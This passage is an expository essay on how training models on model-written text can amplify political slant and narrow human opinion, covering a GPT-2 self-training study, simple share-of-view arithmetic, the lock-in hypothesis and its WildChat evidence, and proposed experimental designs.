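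In *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025), researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text and measured the political slant of its sentence continuations. According to Holistic AI, the test was based on US political news. The model leaned further right with each generation. The researchers tried three remedies for model collapse, including accumulation, but the slant kept growing even when the quality of the text held up. Different groups of the model's artificial neurons were associated with the slant and the collapse, which also suggests separate causes.

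The rightward direction may be specific to GPT-2 and its training. The open models that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left, so a similar loop might push them further left, or post-training might prevent any change. More generally, preventing collapse does not necessarily prevent a slant from growing.

Adding model output to the old training text, rather than replacing it, makes random errors cancel out, but it can only slow an error that always goes in the same direction. Suppose that 40% of human text on a subject supports a certain view, and that every model expresses the view 10% less often than its training text did. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, the share falls to 14% after ten generations. If each generation instead adds an equal batch of text to everything before it, the view still makes up 33% of the total after ten generations and about 26% after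 a hundred.

Fresh human text sets a limit. If models write a fraction m of each new training set and people write the rest, the view's share settles at

0.4(1 − m) / (1 − 0.9m)

When m is one third, about the level that Visokay and colleagues found for English pages, the share settles at 38%, two points below where it began. When m is 90%, it settles at 21%. By this estimate, a slight slant in models' writing should not yet do much damage through training alone. But the estimate assumes that the people who write the other two thirds have taken none of their opinions from models.

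An experiment on slant also needs a control for repeated training, since a model can become more extreme by seeing the same material too often. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether training on model-written biographies strengthens or weakens the links that models make between social groups and professions. In one condition, a single model trains repeatedly on human biographies. In another, each new model starts from the same base and trains on biographies written by the previous model. The same design would work for political or moral opinions.

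### The lock-in hypothesis

If people take opinions from models, and models then train on what those people write, human text no longer corrects the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief that new evidence would hardly change.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each makes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The AI also learns from what the people believe, and the people learn from the AI. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's opinion partly repeats its own, so both count the same evidence again and again. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Lock-in occurs if

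(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so each time an opinion goes from the people to the AI and back, the confidence behind it grows by 21%. Real measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence per round, so they soon have almost no influence, and early errors become permanent. In simulations, the group found the right answer when the product was 0.9 and settled on a wrong one in every run when it was 1.1.

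Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, because a large N seems to make lock-in almost certain. They add that people, at least, tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. If the AI takes an average, with weights for all the people that add up to one, then (N − 1) × λ₁ is 1 and the size of the group no longer matters. Lock-in then requires λ₂ to be above 1, so people must trust the AI more than themselves. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether training treats a million similar opinions as a million pieces of evidence or as one average. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the permanent error, which could be small enough to do little harm, as when a group is certain that the answer is 10.1 and it is actually 10.

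They next simulated 100 people with copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, using four debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Another copy summarised all their opinions and presented the summary to them as an expert's view. The group moved close to one end of the scale in all four debates. In the debate over whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions that began on opposite sides were almost identical after 200 rounds. But every participant was the same model, so some may have drifted towards its default opinion. A comparison in which the expert could not see the group's opinions would show how much the feedback loop contributed. The simulation also gave the participants no new facts that might have changed their minds.

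Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over time, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed individual heavy users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

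Slow social trends are less likely to explain changes at the moment of an update, so these changes are better evidence than the overall decline. But an update can also change what people use a chatbot for. Someone who starts to use it mainly for programming may mention fewer moral ideas without giving any up. The study also did not follow an opinion from users into a new model and back to users. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and suggest randomised trials, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

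### Three changes that are easy to confuse

Opinions may become less varied because a minority view disappears by chance, because models amplify an existing slant, or because a new idea spreads and pushes out the others. Running the same training loop several times from the same starting text would help tell these causes apart.

| Change | What repeated runs would show | Effect of keeping the old text |
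|---|---|---|
| A minority view disappears by chance | Different views disappear in different runs | Prevents most losses |
| An existing slant grows | The same side gains in nearly every run | Slows the change |
| A new idea spreads | An idea rises from almost nothing, and does so again when researchers add it to other runs | Helps only if the old text contains a rival to it |

Studies of collapse can miss the third process, because they usually measure how much of the original text survives. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, "wringed", a form that careful writers almost never use, replaced "wrung". Bestvater and colleagues found that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled in frequency on the web between 2023 and 2026. That rise shows that models can make a rare form common, but later models may not have learned it from earlier ones, since post-training could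 have taught each of them the habit separately.

A new idea grows through the loop only if each new model expresses it more often than its training text did, or if people publish it more readily than rival ideas. A false claim on an obscure subject has an advantage because the older text may contain nothing to compete with it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" lasted from one model to the next in this way.

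An experiment on opinions could combine all three. Researchers could give a model text in which some debates are evenly balanced, some have a 5% minority view and some contain one invented claim. They would train ten generations in several separate runs, varying the amount of fresh human text. In one set of runs they would publish everything, in another only what a quality filter prefers, and in a third only what human readers choose to share. The third set matters most for the real web because readers may prefer a surprising claim to an accurate one, while a filter that checks only clarity would let both through.
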